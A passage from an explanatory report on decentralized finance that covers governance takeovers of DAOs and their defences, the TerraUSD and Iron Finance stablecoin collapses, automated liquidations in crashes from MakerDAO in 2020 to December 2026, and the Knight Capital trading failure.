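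Attackers failed in five of the six cases where somebody could block the proposal and succeeded in all four where nobody could. But ten cases is a small sample, and the researchers found them through news reports, blog posts and conversations with experts, which probably miss many small or abandoned attempts. Attackers may also avoid DAOs where someone alert can veto proposals, in which case the figures understate how much a veto helps.

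Voters can occasionally defeat an attack by themselves. In November 2023, members of the DAO behind Indexed Finance, an abandoned investment protocol, narrowly outvoted an attacker who was after the assets it still controlled, after one of the founders appealed for help. Six days later, a second attacker arrived with enough votes to win. But members were already voting on a proposal to lock the assets permanently, and the attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on it. Neither side wanted the assets lost, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. The DAO then gave control to a multisignature wallet run by former contributors.

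### Abracadabra changes its quorum

Insiders can also take control by reinterpreting the rules. Abracadabra issued a stablecoin called Magic Internet Money (MIM) and once held more than $6 billion. In late September 2026, the team running it proposed to close the protocol and pay MIM's holders four cents on the dollar. The team counted only $900,000 in usable backing for 22 million MIM. The vote attracted about 100 million tokens, short of the quorum of 3 billion.

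In October, the team put the same plan to a second vote and declared in the proposal that the quorum was now 300 million tokens, worth about $26,000. Two accounts voted. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, traced 296 million of the votes to a wallet labelled as the protocol's treasury. The proposal's author cast the other 100 million, and had bought nearly all of those tokens with money that came mostly from the same wallet. Snapshot, the voting website, still showed the proposal as rejected, but the team treated it as passed.

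The team had a valid reason to lower the quorum from 3 billion tokens. It put the total supply at just over a billion, so no vote could have reached the old quorum, and it couldn't reach the former colleagues who could change the setting on Snapshot. But the team applied the new quorum to the same vote that introduced it, and the proposal would have missed even this lower figure without the treasury's tokens.

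Critics had further reasons for suspicion. *Abracadabra blames hacks for shutdown amid 'looting' claims* (Harrison, 2026) reports that two voters approved the transfer of the protocol to new managers in June, and that more than $8 million left its accounts without explanation in July. The closure plan did not mention this money. Mikko Ohtamaa, who runs a trading software company, called the plan "treasury looting". The team blamed the closure on a series of hacks, which had left $21 million in bad debt. Whoever is right, people at Abracadabra enforced a decision that the software had recorded as rejected. This is the reverse of what happened at Term Finance, where the software accepted a decision that the depositors never wanted.

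### Defences and what they cost

A veto has the best record of the available defences, but whoever holds it can also block decisions that most members want. At Venus, another lending protocol, a majority of votes supported a proposal to take over the treasury, and the veto holder cancelled it. Most people would call that a rescue, but the code treats an attacker's majority the same as any other. A veto alone gives its holder less power than Arbitrum's council has, because the council can also move money. Someone still has to read every proposal, as the Yuan Finance case showed. Of the 48 large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 15 had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal.

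A delay between a proposal's approval and its execution keeps the vote open to everyone but slows down every decision, including urgent repairs. Of the 24 DAOs in the study that vote on the blockchain, nine had no such delay and the rest had one to three days. A delay gives depositors who notice the proposal time to leave, even if nobody can cancel it. The proposal should not be able to shorten or remove its own delay. *SoK* suggests more generally that DAOs limit what a vote can do, for instance by capping how much of the treasury one proposal may spend. Such limits restrict the members as well as anyone who captures their votes.

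A higher quorum makes votes harder to win, but where turnout is low it may also prevent the DAO from deciding anything. At Abracadabra, this gave the managers an excuse to set a new quorum themselves. Quorums also do little against an attacker who has enough votes to make up the shortfall.

Locking tokens raises the attacker's cost more directly. Pahari and colleagues found that six of the DAOs use only a waiting period before people can withdraw tokens used for voting, while nine use only extra votes for those who commit their tokens for longer. Either way, the attacker can't sell before traders learn of the theft, so Q falls. Honest members also have to tie up their money, and many prefer, as at Curve, to hand their votes to a service that spares them the wait.

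Some designers have tried to reduce the power of wealth itself. Under quadratic voting, a wallet's votes equal the square root of its tokens, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes instead of 10,000. The weakness is that one person can open many wallets. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) models a buyer who splits a fixed budget of tokens among wallets and pays a cost for each. In a simple version, the budget is *a*, each wallet costs *c*, and the buyer opens *n* of them. Each wallet then holds (*a* − *nc*)/*n* tokens, and the total number of votes is

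√(*n*(*a* − *nc*)).

This is largest when *n* = *a*/2*c*, which gives *a*/(2√*c*) votes. If each wallet costs one token, 10,000 tokens buy 5,000 votes and 100,000 tokens buy 50,000. Votes are again proportional to wealth for members who split their tokens this way, while an honest member who keeps 10,000 tokens in one wallet has only 100 votes. Checking that each voter is a different person would solve this, but members would have to give up some of their anonymity, and someone would have to decide who qualifies.

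The defences that restrict openness least are those against last-minute voting. On the final day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal, and three other DAOs in the study extend the vote by two days if it reaches its quorum late. Pahari and colleagues think such a rule would probably have defeated the proposal at Compound. It takes power only from people who rely on surprise, yet 44 of the 48 DAOs had no such rule.

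### The same agent or a tool in new hands

A company usually remains the same organization after a hostile takeover. Its staff, contracts and most of its policies continue, and the new owner has to work through them to change the company's aims. Whether a captured DAO also remains the same depends on which part of it counts as the agent. If the agent is the code, a takeover often leaves it unchanged. If the agent is the token holders as a group, a buyer with most of the votes has replaced the group's opinions with the buyer's own.

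The whole organization is the better candidate for the agent, and on that view the cases differ. Compound stayed the same agent, because its delegates and advisers kept defending its existing aims after losing the vote, and the settlement turned Humpy's demand into something the DAO itself would control. Humpy changed Compound's policy much as an aggressive shareholder changes a company's.

At Term Finance, by contrast, the vault's DAO had almost no voters and nobody who reconciled its decisions, so there was probably no group agent for the attacker to capture, only an unattended voting system. Beanstalk did have a community with its own aims, but the attacker's majority lasted for only one transaction, so members had no chance to go along with it. The attacker used their voting system without ever representing the group.

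Abracadabra is the hardest case because its managers had been running the organization since June and could claim to speak for it. But according to Pettit, a group's voice has authority only because its members go along with it, and votes from two accounts, cast largely with the treasury's own tokens or money, are poor evidence that the members did. The DAO's own recognition rule also contradicted this claim. The closure therefore looks more like a decision the managers made with the DAO's assets than one the DAO made about itself.

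## The collapse of algorithmic stablecoins

An algorithmic stablecoin relies on automatic rules for issuing and redeeming it, rather than on full outside reserves, to hold its price. The best-known failure is TerraUSD, which was meant to stay at one dollar but lost more than 80 percent of its value within a week in May 2022. Unlike the attacks on Beanstalk and Term Finance, the collapse did not require anyone to capture a vote. The software kept following its rules, which made the losses worse.

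### How TerraUSD was meant to hold a dollar

Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded Terraform Labs in 2018. The company built the Terra blockchain and its currency, Luna, whose price moved freely, and launched the stablecoin TerraUSD in 2020. A smart contract let anyone exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly issued Luna, or a dollar's worth of Luna for one new TerraUSD. From late 2021, the contract destroyed all the tokens it received in these exchanges.

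Traders seeking a profit would keep the price at a dollar. If TerraUSD fell to 95 cents, a trader could buy a million TerraUSD for $950,000, exchange them for $1 million of Luna, sell the Luna and keep $50,000 before fees. The purchase would push the price of TerraUSD up, and the exchange would reduce the supply. If TerraUSD rose to $1.05, the trader could do the reverse, exchanging $1 million of Luna for a million TerraUSD and selling them for $1,050,000.

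The contract got Luna's price from an oracle that collected prices from crypto exchanges every 30 seconds. *Anatomy of a Run*, a study of the crash by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, explains how someone could manipulate this system. They could push Luna's price down, swap TerraUSD for a large amount of cheap Luna, push the price back up and swap the Luna for more TerraUSD than they started with. To prevent this, the contract charged higher fees once swaps exceeded a daily limit, which was $293 million by February 2022.

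### The arithmetic of redemption

Holders could redeem each TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna, so redemptions created more Luna as its price fell. When Luna costs $80, redeeming a billion TerraUSD creates 12.5 million Luna. At $8, the same redemption creates 125 million, and at 80 cents it creates 1.25 billion.

Suppose that 350 million Luna exist and that buyers value the whole supply the same however many there are. At $80 each, they are worth $28 billion, and redeeming a billion TerraUSD raises the supply to 362.5 million and lowers the price to $77.24, a fall of 3.4 percent. At $8 each, they are worth $2.8 billion, and the same redemption raises the supply to 475 million and lowers the price to $5.89, a fall of 26 percent. Redeeming the next billion TerraUSD would create about 170 million more Luna.

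More generally, let *M* be the total market value of Luna and *U* the amount of TerraUSD outstanding. Each small redemption increases the number of Luna by a fraction equal to its size divided by *M*. If *M* stays constant, redeeming all the TerraUSD multiplies the number of Luna by

e^(*U*/*M*).

About 18.5 billion TerraUSD existed in May 2022. If Luna's total market value *M* stayed at $28 billion, redeeming them all would nearly double the number of Luna. At $2.8 billion, it would multiply the number by about 740. Both estimates are optimistic, because *M* would also fall as people lost confidence.

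The system was therefore stable only while Luna's market value stayed well above the value of the outstanding TerraUSD and holders believed it would stay there. Their belief mattered because anyone who expected mass redemptions had reason to sell Luna first, which would lower its price before the redemptions began.

Liu and colleagues point out that redemptions need not lower Luna's price if buyers understand what they own. If buyers value the whole system at $46.5 billion and subtract the $18.5 billion that TerraUSD holders can claim, $28 billion is left for Luna, or $80 each. Redeeming a billion TerraUSD reduces the claims by a billion, so Luna's total value rises to $29 billion, which is still $80 each when divided among 362.5 million Luna. But social media discussions suggest that many buyers priced Luna with little regard for the amount of TerraUSD outstanding.

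### Anchor's interest

Much of the demand for TerraUSD came from Anchor, a savings and lending protocol on Terra that paid depositors about 19.5 percent a year. Aave and Compound paid around 2 to 3 percent on comparable stablecoins in early 2022. Just before the crash, Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD.

Anchor's income never covered this interest. It also subsidized borrowers, and many people borrowed from Anchor just to deposit the money there again. Such loans often made up as much as 60 percent of all its loans. By April 2022, the subsidies had reached $6 million a day. Terraform and an affiliated foundation had twice refilled the fund that paid the subsidies, with $71 million in July 2021 and 510 million TerraUSD in February 2022, which they got by converting Luna. The interest that attracted people to TerraUSD thus depended on Luna's price staying high.

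Anchor was a DAO, and its voters had a reason to keep the rate high. Holders of its governance token earned more as deposits grew, while much of the risk fell on people who held Luna. In March 2022 the voters agreed to let the rate fall, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points a month. At that pace, the rate would have taken 11 months to reach 3 percent. The change took effect on 1 May, and the run began six days later.

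### The run of May 2022

Luna peaked at $119.18 on 5 April and then fell along with other cryptocurrencies. By 7 May, its total value exceeded that of the outstanding TerraUSD by only about $4 billion. That day, two accounts withdrew almost 400 million TerraUSD from Anchor. That evening, Terraform removed 150 million TerraUSD from a trading pool on the exchange Curve, as part of a planned move to a new pool. The removal should not have alarmed anyone, because the pool still held as many of the other stablecoins that sellers of TerraUSD would receive as it had before. But four minutes later, one of the two accounts sold 85 million TerraUSD in a single trade, and others followed. TerraUSD fell to 2.5 percent below a dollar before Terraform's trading programs brought the price most of the way back.

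TerraUSD stayed close to a dollar until the evening of 9 May, when the total value of Luna fell to that of all outstanding TerraUSD. Many holders took this as a sign that Luna could no longer cover their claims, and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents. From 7 to 13 May, users exchanged 7.42 billion TerraUSD for Luna. The supply of Luna rose from less than a billion on 11 May to 5.89 trillion two days later, by which time its price had fallen to about a ten-thousandth of a cent and TerraUSD was below 20 cents. Investors in the two tokens lost more than $40 billion, according to US prosecutors.

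The fee for swapping TerraUSD for Luna through Terra's contract rose almost as much as the discount on TerraUSD, so traders could make little profit from restoring the price. Most Anchor depositors sold on exchanges instead, and Liu and colleagues estimate that at most 700 million of Anchor's 12 billion TerraUSD went through the contract. A higher daily limit on swaps would have strengthened the traders' incentive, but it would also have created new Luna faster.

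Large depositors withdrew first. Accounts with more than 10 million TerraUSD in Anchor had withdrawn nearly everything by the end of 12 May. Those with 1,000 to 10,000 started withdrawing almost two days later and still had about half of their money there. Accounts with less than 1,000 were, on average, still adding money until 10 May, perhaps because their owners thought TerraUSD was a bargain. Average losses ranged from 26 percent for the largest accounts to 76 percent for the smallest.

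Among all but the largest accounts, those that had used several exchanges or moved tokens between blockchains lost less than others with similar balances, while older accounts tended to lose more. This may be because the owners of older accounts had seen TerraUSD recover from an earlier fall in 2021. Everyone could see the large withdrawals on the public ledger, but interpreting them quickly took skill and time. The ledger also let large investors watch one another and leave sooner, which accelerated the run.

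Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that a single outsider caused the crash by manipulating the market. Whether any seller had inside information is a separate, disputed question. The Block's *Terraform Labs sues Jane Street for alleged insider trading* (2026) reports that the administrator winding up Terraform accused the trading firm Jane Street of using such information. Jane Street denied it and asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Seeks Dismissal of Terraform Insider-Trading Suit* (2026).

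### The people behind the algorithm

People repeatedly stepped in to support TerraUSD, which Kwon had promoted as a system that ran largely by itself. In January 2022, he announced the Luna Foundation Guard, a supposedly independent body that would hold reserves, mostly bitcoin, to defend the price. An audit report found that the foundation and Terraform spent about $2.5 billion on TerraUSD and Luna during the run. *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* (2022) gives a figure of more than $3 billion. Prosecutors later said that Kwon had a misleading "third party audit" distributed after the crash. They did not identify that audit, and it could be the one cited here, so the $2.5 billion figure should be treated with some caution.

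Even $3 billion would have covered only about a sixth of the TerraUSD outstanding. Traders knew roughly how much the foundation held, so they could make this comparison themselves.

The new Luna tokens also carried voting rights. As the supply grew into the trillions, the tokens became almost worthless and buyers could have taken control of the blockchain, so Terraform converted a large amount of its own TerraUSD into Luna to protect its position. On 13 May, Terra's operators halted the blockchain and Binance suspended trading in Luna, according to *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024). The halt lasted a few days, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2022). Terra's successor blockchain has no algorithmic stablecoin.

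Fear of such a halt may have contributed to the run. In a model by the economist Harald Uhlig, holders sell once they think an eventual suspension of redemptions is likely enough. Applied to the trading data, the model implies that most waited until they thought a suspension was rather likely. The power to halt a failing system can therefore give people a reason to leave early, even if using it would limit the damage.

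The most consequential intervention took place in secret in May 2021, when Luna fell from $16 to $4 and TerraUSD dropped below 92 cents. Kwon credited the algorithm when TerraUSD recovered. But according to the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Terraform had made a verbal deal with Tai Mo Shan, a subsidiary of the trading firm Jump. Terraform gave Tai Mo Shan firm rights to Luna at a discount, and Tai Mo Shan bought more than $20 million of TerraUSD. An earlier SEC lawsuit put Jump's net purchases at over 62 million TerraUSD. Tai Mo Shan later made about $73 million by selling the Luna.

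Tai Mo Shan settled for $123 million without admitting or denying the SEC's finding that it had negligently misled investors. In its *Notice of Proposed Plan of Distribution and Opportunity for Comment* (2026), the SEC proposed distributing the settlement to people who lost money on TerraUSD bought between the 2021 rescue and the start of the final run. A proposed class action by investors against Jump can largely proceed, according to Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*.

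The same approach could not work a year later, when the TerraUSD market was about nine times larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that secrecy had also helped in 2021, because people who didn't know about the purchases took the recovery as proof that the system was stable.

### The prosecution of Do Kwon

In August 2025, Kwon pleaded guilty in New York to wire fraud and to conspiracy to commit commodities, securities and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Do Kwon Pleads Guilty To Fraud* (2025) lists several deceptions besides the secret rescue. Kwon controlled the supposedly independent foundation and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Kwon and Terraform also secretly controlled Mirror, an investment protocol they claimed to have no part in governing. Terraform copied transactions from Chai, a Korean payment service, onto the Terra blockchain to make it appear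 that Chai was using it.

On 11 December 2025, the judge sentenced Kwon to 15 years in prison and ordered the forfeiture of more than $19 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*. Prosecutors had asked for 12 years, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Do Kwon Should Get 12 Years for ‘Colossal’ Crypto Fraud, US Says* (2025). The conviction established that Kwon lied about how well the algorithm worked, but left open whether an honest company could have made the same algorithm work.

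### Iron Finance and Dai

Iron Finance's stablecoin, IRON, failed a year before TerraUSD, although it had much larger reserves for its size. About 75 cents of each IRON was backed by USDC, a stablecoin with reserves in traditional assets. The other 25 cents was backed by Iron Finance's own token, TITAN. On 16 June 2021, large sales drove TITAN from $60 to almost nothing within hours.

Adams and Ibert (2022), in *Runs on Algorithmic Stablecoins*, traced part of the failure to the contract's use of a ten-minute average for TITAN's price, which lagged behind the market price in a crash. If the average is $60 but TITAN now sells for $30, a user can create one IRON with 75 cents in USDC and 12.5 cents' worth of TITAN, which the contract counts as 25 cents. The user can then sell the IRON at a profit for anything above 87.5 cents, and these sales push its price down.

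The contract could also raise the share of USDC required for new IRON, but only by a quarter of a percentage point an hour, so going from 75 to 100 percent would have taken 100 hours. As with Terra, holders with the largest accounts sold first, while those with small accounts bought. IRON eventually settled at around 75 cents, the value of the USDC backing it.

Dai, the stablecoin that Maker's DAO governs, has survived with a different design. To borrow newly created Dai, a user must deposit other cryptocurrency worth more than the loan. If someone deposits $150 of ether to borrow 100 Dai (worth $100) and ether falls by 20 percent, the deposit is still worth $120. A loss of faith in Dai also wouldn't make ether worthless, whereas Luna's value depended heavily on faith in Terra. The disadvantages are that users must tie up more money than they borrow, and that a fast enough crash can still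 leave the loans without enough collateral.

Dai's price often strayed from a dollar until Maker added stablecoins backed by traditional assets to its reserves, according to Liu and colleagues. Dai thus came to rely partly on tokens that outside companies issue and can freeze. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law, covers coins with reserves such as cash and government debt. According to the Richmond Fed, the law's definition excludes both algorithmic stablecoins and those backed by cryptocurrency.

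### Flawed design or bad settings

Seven months before TerraUSD collapsed, *Built to Fail* (Clements, 2021) argued that all algorithmic stablecoins are inherently fragile. They need a minimum level of demand, traders who choose to correct the price, and accurate price information. A crisis can remove all of these at once, and no trader has a duty to step in. Clements warned that Terra's many applications resembled "standing dominos" because they all depended on its stablecoins.

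Terra's failure fits the argument about demand and traders well. Iron Finance better fits the argument about information, because its ten-minute average was too slow. Later research has mostly agreed with Clements. *Stablecoins* (2025), a survey, cites an analysis by Saengchote and Samphantharak, who found several bubble-like patterns in IRON's history and argue that coins relying on a second token without collateral are prone to them. *Defending the Peg* (2026) also attributes TerraUSD's collapse to its design, made worse by panic.

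Others can reply that Terra's settings were at fault, because Anchor paid far too much interest, the supply of TerraUSD grew too large relative to Luna, and the reserve was too small. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the fragility to these policies and say they cannot be certain that the run was inevitable. Iron Finance is unusually good evidence for this view because it ran the same code on a second blockchain with a separate token, STEEL. That version of IRON kept its price on the day the other one collapsed, which would be surprising if the design alone decided the outcome.

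But STEEL fell more slowly and less far than TITAN, so the second version faced an easier test. TerraUSD's recovery in 2021 is weak evidence too, given the secret purchases. Some of the bad settings were also hard to improve. Adams and Ibert point out that using TITAN's latest price instead of an average would have made the contract easier to manipulate.

Economic models that Liu and colleagues cite suggest a way to reconcile the two views, since they show that stablecoins without outside collateral can withstand small shocks but remain vulnerable to large ones. Better settings would let such a coin survive a larger shock, but the danger would remain as long as the coin pays holders in a token whose value depends on the coin's own success. Outside reserves remove the danger only for the part of the coin's value they cover, as IRON's fall to 75 cents illustrates. A fully backed coin would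 have little need for the algorithm and would lose its main selling point, the ability to grow without reserves. Clements's view is therefore closer to the truth, although Terra's settings explain much of the timing and scale of its collapse.

### A rule that works only while people trust it

Terra's code could fix how many Luna a person received, but it couldn't make anyone buy them, whereas a two-day timelock lasts two days whatever people believe. People who checked Terra's contract could confirm that it would issue a dollar's worth of Luna at the latest reported price, but not that the Luna would still be worth a dollar when they sold it, because that depended on what everyone else expected.

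A good track record is weak evidence that a redemption rule like TerraUSD's is sound. While people trust the coin, few redeem it, and each redemption creates little new Luna, so the system appears to work. Anyone judging an automated institution by how it came through a crisis needs to know whether people propped it up, as they did with TerraUSD in 2021.

Banks depend on trust too, and Iron Finance called its failure "the world's first large-scale crypto bank run". Clements rejects the comparison because governments insure bank deposits and supervise the banks in return. Terra had no outside guarantor, so the company that profited from TerraUSD also had to rescue it. Being open about the rescue would have been fairer to investors, but the reserve announced publicly in 2022 did not stop the run.

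## Automated lending and trading under market stress

Lending protocols are designed to sell a borrower's collateral if its value falls too low, but no contract can make anyone buy it, a weakness they share with Terra. Several crashes have tested these rules and similar ones on exchanges. Most forced sales went as planned, and the failures had a few distinct causes.

### How a protocol sells collateral

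A protocol can't check a borrower's income or take them to court, so it lends only against assets worth more than the loan. Suppose Ben deposits 10 ether at $2,000 each and borrows $12,000 in stablecoins. The protocol counts 80 percent of the ether's value, or $16,000, towards the loan. Dividing that by the debt gives what Aave calls the "health factor", which is 1.33 for Ben. If it falls below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral, plus a bonus. This forced sale is called a liquidation.

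Ben's health factor falls below 1 when ether falls below $1,500. Suppose a liquidator repays half his debt, $6,000, when ether is at $1,450. With a 5 percent bonus, the liquidator receives 4.34 ether, worth $6,300. Ben keeps 5.66 ether, worth $8,200, against a remaining debt of $6,000. His health factor rises to 1.09, and the liquidation has cost him $300.

Aave's liquidation bonus is about 5 percent (*A Cross-Chain Event-Driven Data Infrastructure for Aave Protocol Analytics and Applications*, 2025). It makes liquidation more expensive for borrowers than a traditional margin call, in which a lender asks for more money (*Measuring DeFi Risk*, 2026). Attentive borrowers therefore often close their loans before liquidation.

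To protect lenders, liquidators have to act while ether falls from $1,500 to $1,260, a 16 percent drop that may take weeks or less than an hour. Below $1,260, Ben's collateral no longer covers his debt plus the bonus. Liquidators need a correct price, a working network and money to buy with.

### MakerDAO on 12 March 2020

Maker, the DAO behind the stablecoin Dai, had trouble during the coronavirus panic of March 2020. Ether fell 43 percent in a day, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* People rushed to move their money, and the average fee on Ethereum rose more than sixfold. Transactions that offered ordinary fees were delayed, including those that sent new prices to Maker's oracle. At one point the oracle reported $166 when ether was trading at around $130.

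For example, a borrower might have owed 5,000 Dai against 50 ether. Maker required collateral worth 150 percent of the debt, so the loan was safe down to $150 per ether. It looked healthy at the reported price of $166, but when the oracle caught up, the reported price fell straight to $130 and the loan went into liquidation. Some borrowers used programs that would add collateral when the reported price fell to a chosen level, but the price skipped past that level. The oracle's delay did give borrowers who were watching the real market extra time to save their loans.

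Maker sold the collateral by auction, in lots of 50 ether. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that about 1,200 loans went into liquidation and set off 4,447 auctions, and that only four bidders were running programs to take part. One bidder, the Maker Foundation, had technical problems, and another ran out of Dai. The other two began bidding almost nothing and often won, because no rival bid arrived before the auction closed. Bidders obtained more than $8 million of ether this way.

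The 50 ether in the example were worth $6,500. A normal auction would have recovered the 5,000 Dai and a 13 percent penalty, and returned about $850 of ether to the borrower. The contract sold to the highest bidder, as its designers had specified. When that bid was zero, the borrower got nothing back and 5,000 Dai stayed in circulation with no collateral behind them. Across all the auctions, Maker was short by about 5.4 million Dai.

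Maker's members rejected an emergency shutdown and voted for repairs instead. They raised the maximum lot to 500 ether, which meant fewer auctions, and gave bidders more time. They also accepted the stablecoin USDC as collateral. To cover the shortfall, the protocol created 20,980 new governance tokens and sold them for 5.3 million Dai by 29 March, which diluted the existing holders. Maker's voters therefore paid for its lenders' losses, whereas Anchor's voters had left much of their risk to holders of Luna. Borrowers fared worse because members later voted against compensating them.

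In 2021 Maker switched to auctions in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. Buyers can pay with a flash loan, so they no longer need a stock of Dai.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital was a conventional American broker whose managers had full control of its computers. On 1 August 2012, its trading software made trades over about 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what went wrong.

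Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter this code used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest it. In July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused the old function's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

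When customers' orders reached that server, it ran the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the count. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the orders as complete, but the router never received this information.

Knight had several chances to stop the losses. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the disused function. Staff generally didn't read these messages because nobody had set them up as alerts. After trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw unexplained shares accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise an alarm. Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was still running and removed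 the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old code as well.

By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Connecting the $2 million limit to the router would have stopped the trading much earlier, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies elsewhere in the firm. It had also been warned in October 2011, when a desk lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. The firm fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could fail in similar ways. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

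Knight's staff could override the software without a vote or a multisignature wallet. They failed because they didn't know which program was at fault, and each minute they spent finding out was expensive.

### The forced sales of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, news about US tariffs set off the largest single day of crypto liquidations in dollar terms. Most were on exchanges for perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price with mostly borrowed money. Someone who puts down $1,000 for a $10,000 position loses the whole deposit if the price moves 10 percent against them, so the exchange has to close the position before then. If too few people want to trade, the loss exceeds the deposit and someone else has to cover it.

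Hyperliquid, one of these exchanges, passes such losses to winning traders. Its software closes their positions at worse prices than the market offers, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion in 12 minutes and was left $304.5 million short. It then took $704.6 million from winning traders, more than twice the shortfall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes the closures as concentrated within five minutes. Such closures can hurt even cautious traders, because someone who has made two opposite bets to cancel out risk may have the winning bet closed and be left with the losing one.

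Forced sales lower the price, which can force more sales. If each liquidation causes *b* others on average, and *b* is below 1, a single liquidation eventually leads to

1/(1 − *b*)

liquidations in total, counting itself. A *b* of 0.5 doubles the original shock, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, the chain can continue until few vulnerable positions are left. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) found that the chain reaction of October 2025 was "subcritical", meaning below 1. Programs reacting to one another made the crash worse, but it also needed a large shock from outside.

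*Slippage-at-Risk* argues that the losses were predictable because anyone could have seen how few orders the market could absorb. The exchange's weakness may have been predictable, but the timing of a crash is harder to predict. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compared seven crashes from 2022 to 2025 and found that their warning signs differed, so an automatic alarm tuned to one crash could easily miss the next.

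Bad prices also contributed to liquidations. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the price on its own market, liquidated some customers' positions, and later paid compensation. Aave valued USDe at the price of Tether's stablecoin, which stayed near a dollar, so its borrowers kept their collateral. But under that rule, Aave would have overvalued USDe if the token had really collapsed.

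### Aave after the KelpDAO theft, and Balancer

In April 2026, Aave's contracts accepted collateral they should have refused. Thieves who had stolen rsETH from KelpDAO borrowed ether against it, and the software treated it like any other rsETH. Liquidation helps little in such a case, because buyers won't repay a debt to obtain tokens whose backing is in doubt.

Depositors then have reason to leave before others do. A lending pool can pay out only the money it hasn't lent, so the last to ask may have to wait until borrowers repay. About $13 billion left major protocols after the April thefts, according to a Binance Research report covered in BanklessTimes' *Binance Research Flags Record April DeFi Hacks, Triggering $13B Liquidity Exodus* (2026). Aave automatically raises its interest rate as a pool runs low, which encourages borrowers to repay and attracts new deposits, but depositors can't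 tell from a higher rate whether the collateral is sound.

People had to make that judgment, and it took time. In November 2026, nearly seven months after the theft, the risk adviser LlamaRisk proposed freezing rsETH and three other assets on Aave's main market. The four assets together backed $1.03 billion of debt, according to Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026). LlamaRisk wanted Aave to stop relying on tokens that depend on bridges or several layers of other protocols.

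In November 2025, an attacker took more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange run by a DAO. The code for some of its pools rounded numbers slightly in the trader's favour. This error hardly matters when a pool holds a billion units of a token, so the attacker first drained pools until only a few units remained. Each rounding error was then a large share of the balance, and the attacker repeated the trade many times. The code had run for years and passed several audits. Balancer's other pools kept working, but depositors left, and a proposal to close the protocol followed.

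### The crash of December 2026

In early December 2026, government agencies and companies jointly urged businesses to upgrade their digital security, amid reports that AI laboratories had made advances against encryption. Cryptocurrencies depend on encryption, and their prices fell sharply. Bitcoin lost about 10 percent in 30 minutes on the evening of 4 December (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*). It reached a low of about $41,700 (Amyot, 2026, *Markets*), almost a third below its peak three days earlier.

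Crypto exchanges liquidated $3.74 billion of positions in 24 hours, the fifth-largest total on record, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026). Hyperliquid liquidated $646.7 million in a single hour, out of $940 million for the day, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Liquidations Reach $646.7 Million in One-Hour Reading* (2026).

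At Aave, liquidators took ether worth about $44.7 million from three accounts within two hours. Three more accounts held $297 million of ether and would face liquidation if the price fell another 1.5 to 2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* (2026). Anyone could see those thresholds on the blockchain, which helps liquidators prepare but also shows speculators how far they would have to push the price to force a large sale.

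One account had already strained Aave's USDC pool on 1 December by withdrawing 600 million USDC in six minutes. That was about 70 percent of the money available, so only some 260 million remained, and borrowing rates jumped, according to 01 Capital's *Bitcoin Slips Below $60,000 as Stablecoin and DeFi Liquidity Risks Resurface* (2026).

Aave's members had considered a September proposal to let people borrow up to 81 percent of the value of their bitcoin. For someone who borrowed the maximum, it would have reduced the price fall needed to trigger liquidation from 6.4 to 4.7 percent, according to Wright (2026), in *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips*. December's fall would have exceeded either threshold within half an hour. The main danger was to borrowers, because the bitcoin would still have been worth more than the debt at the point of liquidation.

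Early signs suggest lending protocols withstood the crash fairly well. Vaults, lending markets and similar services lost a net $1.55 billion in the week to 6 December, while lending markets alone still held $41.8 billion, according to ASPERN's *DeFi index*. These figures don't show whether every liquidation covered its debt, so smaller losses may still emerge.

### What held

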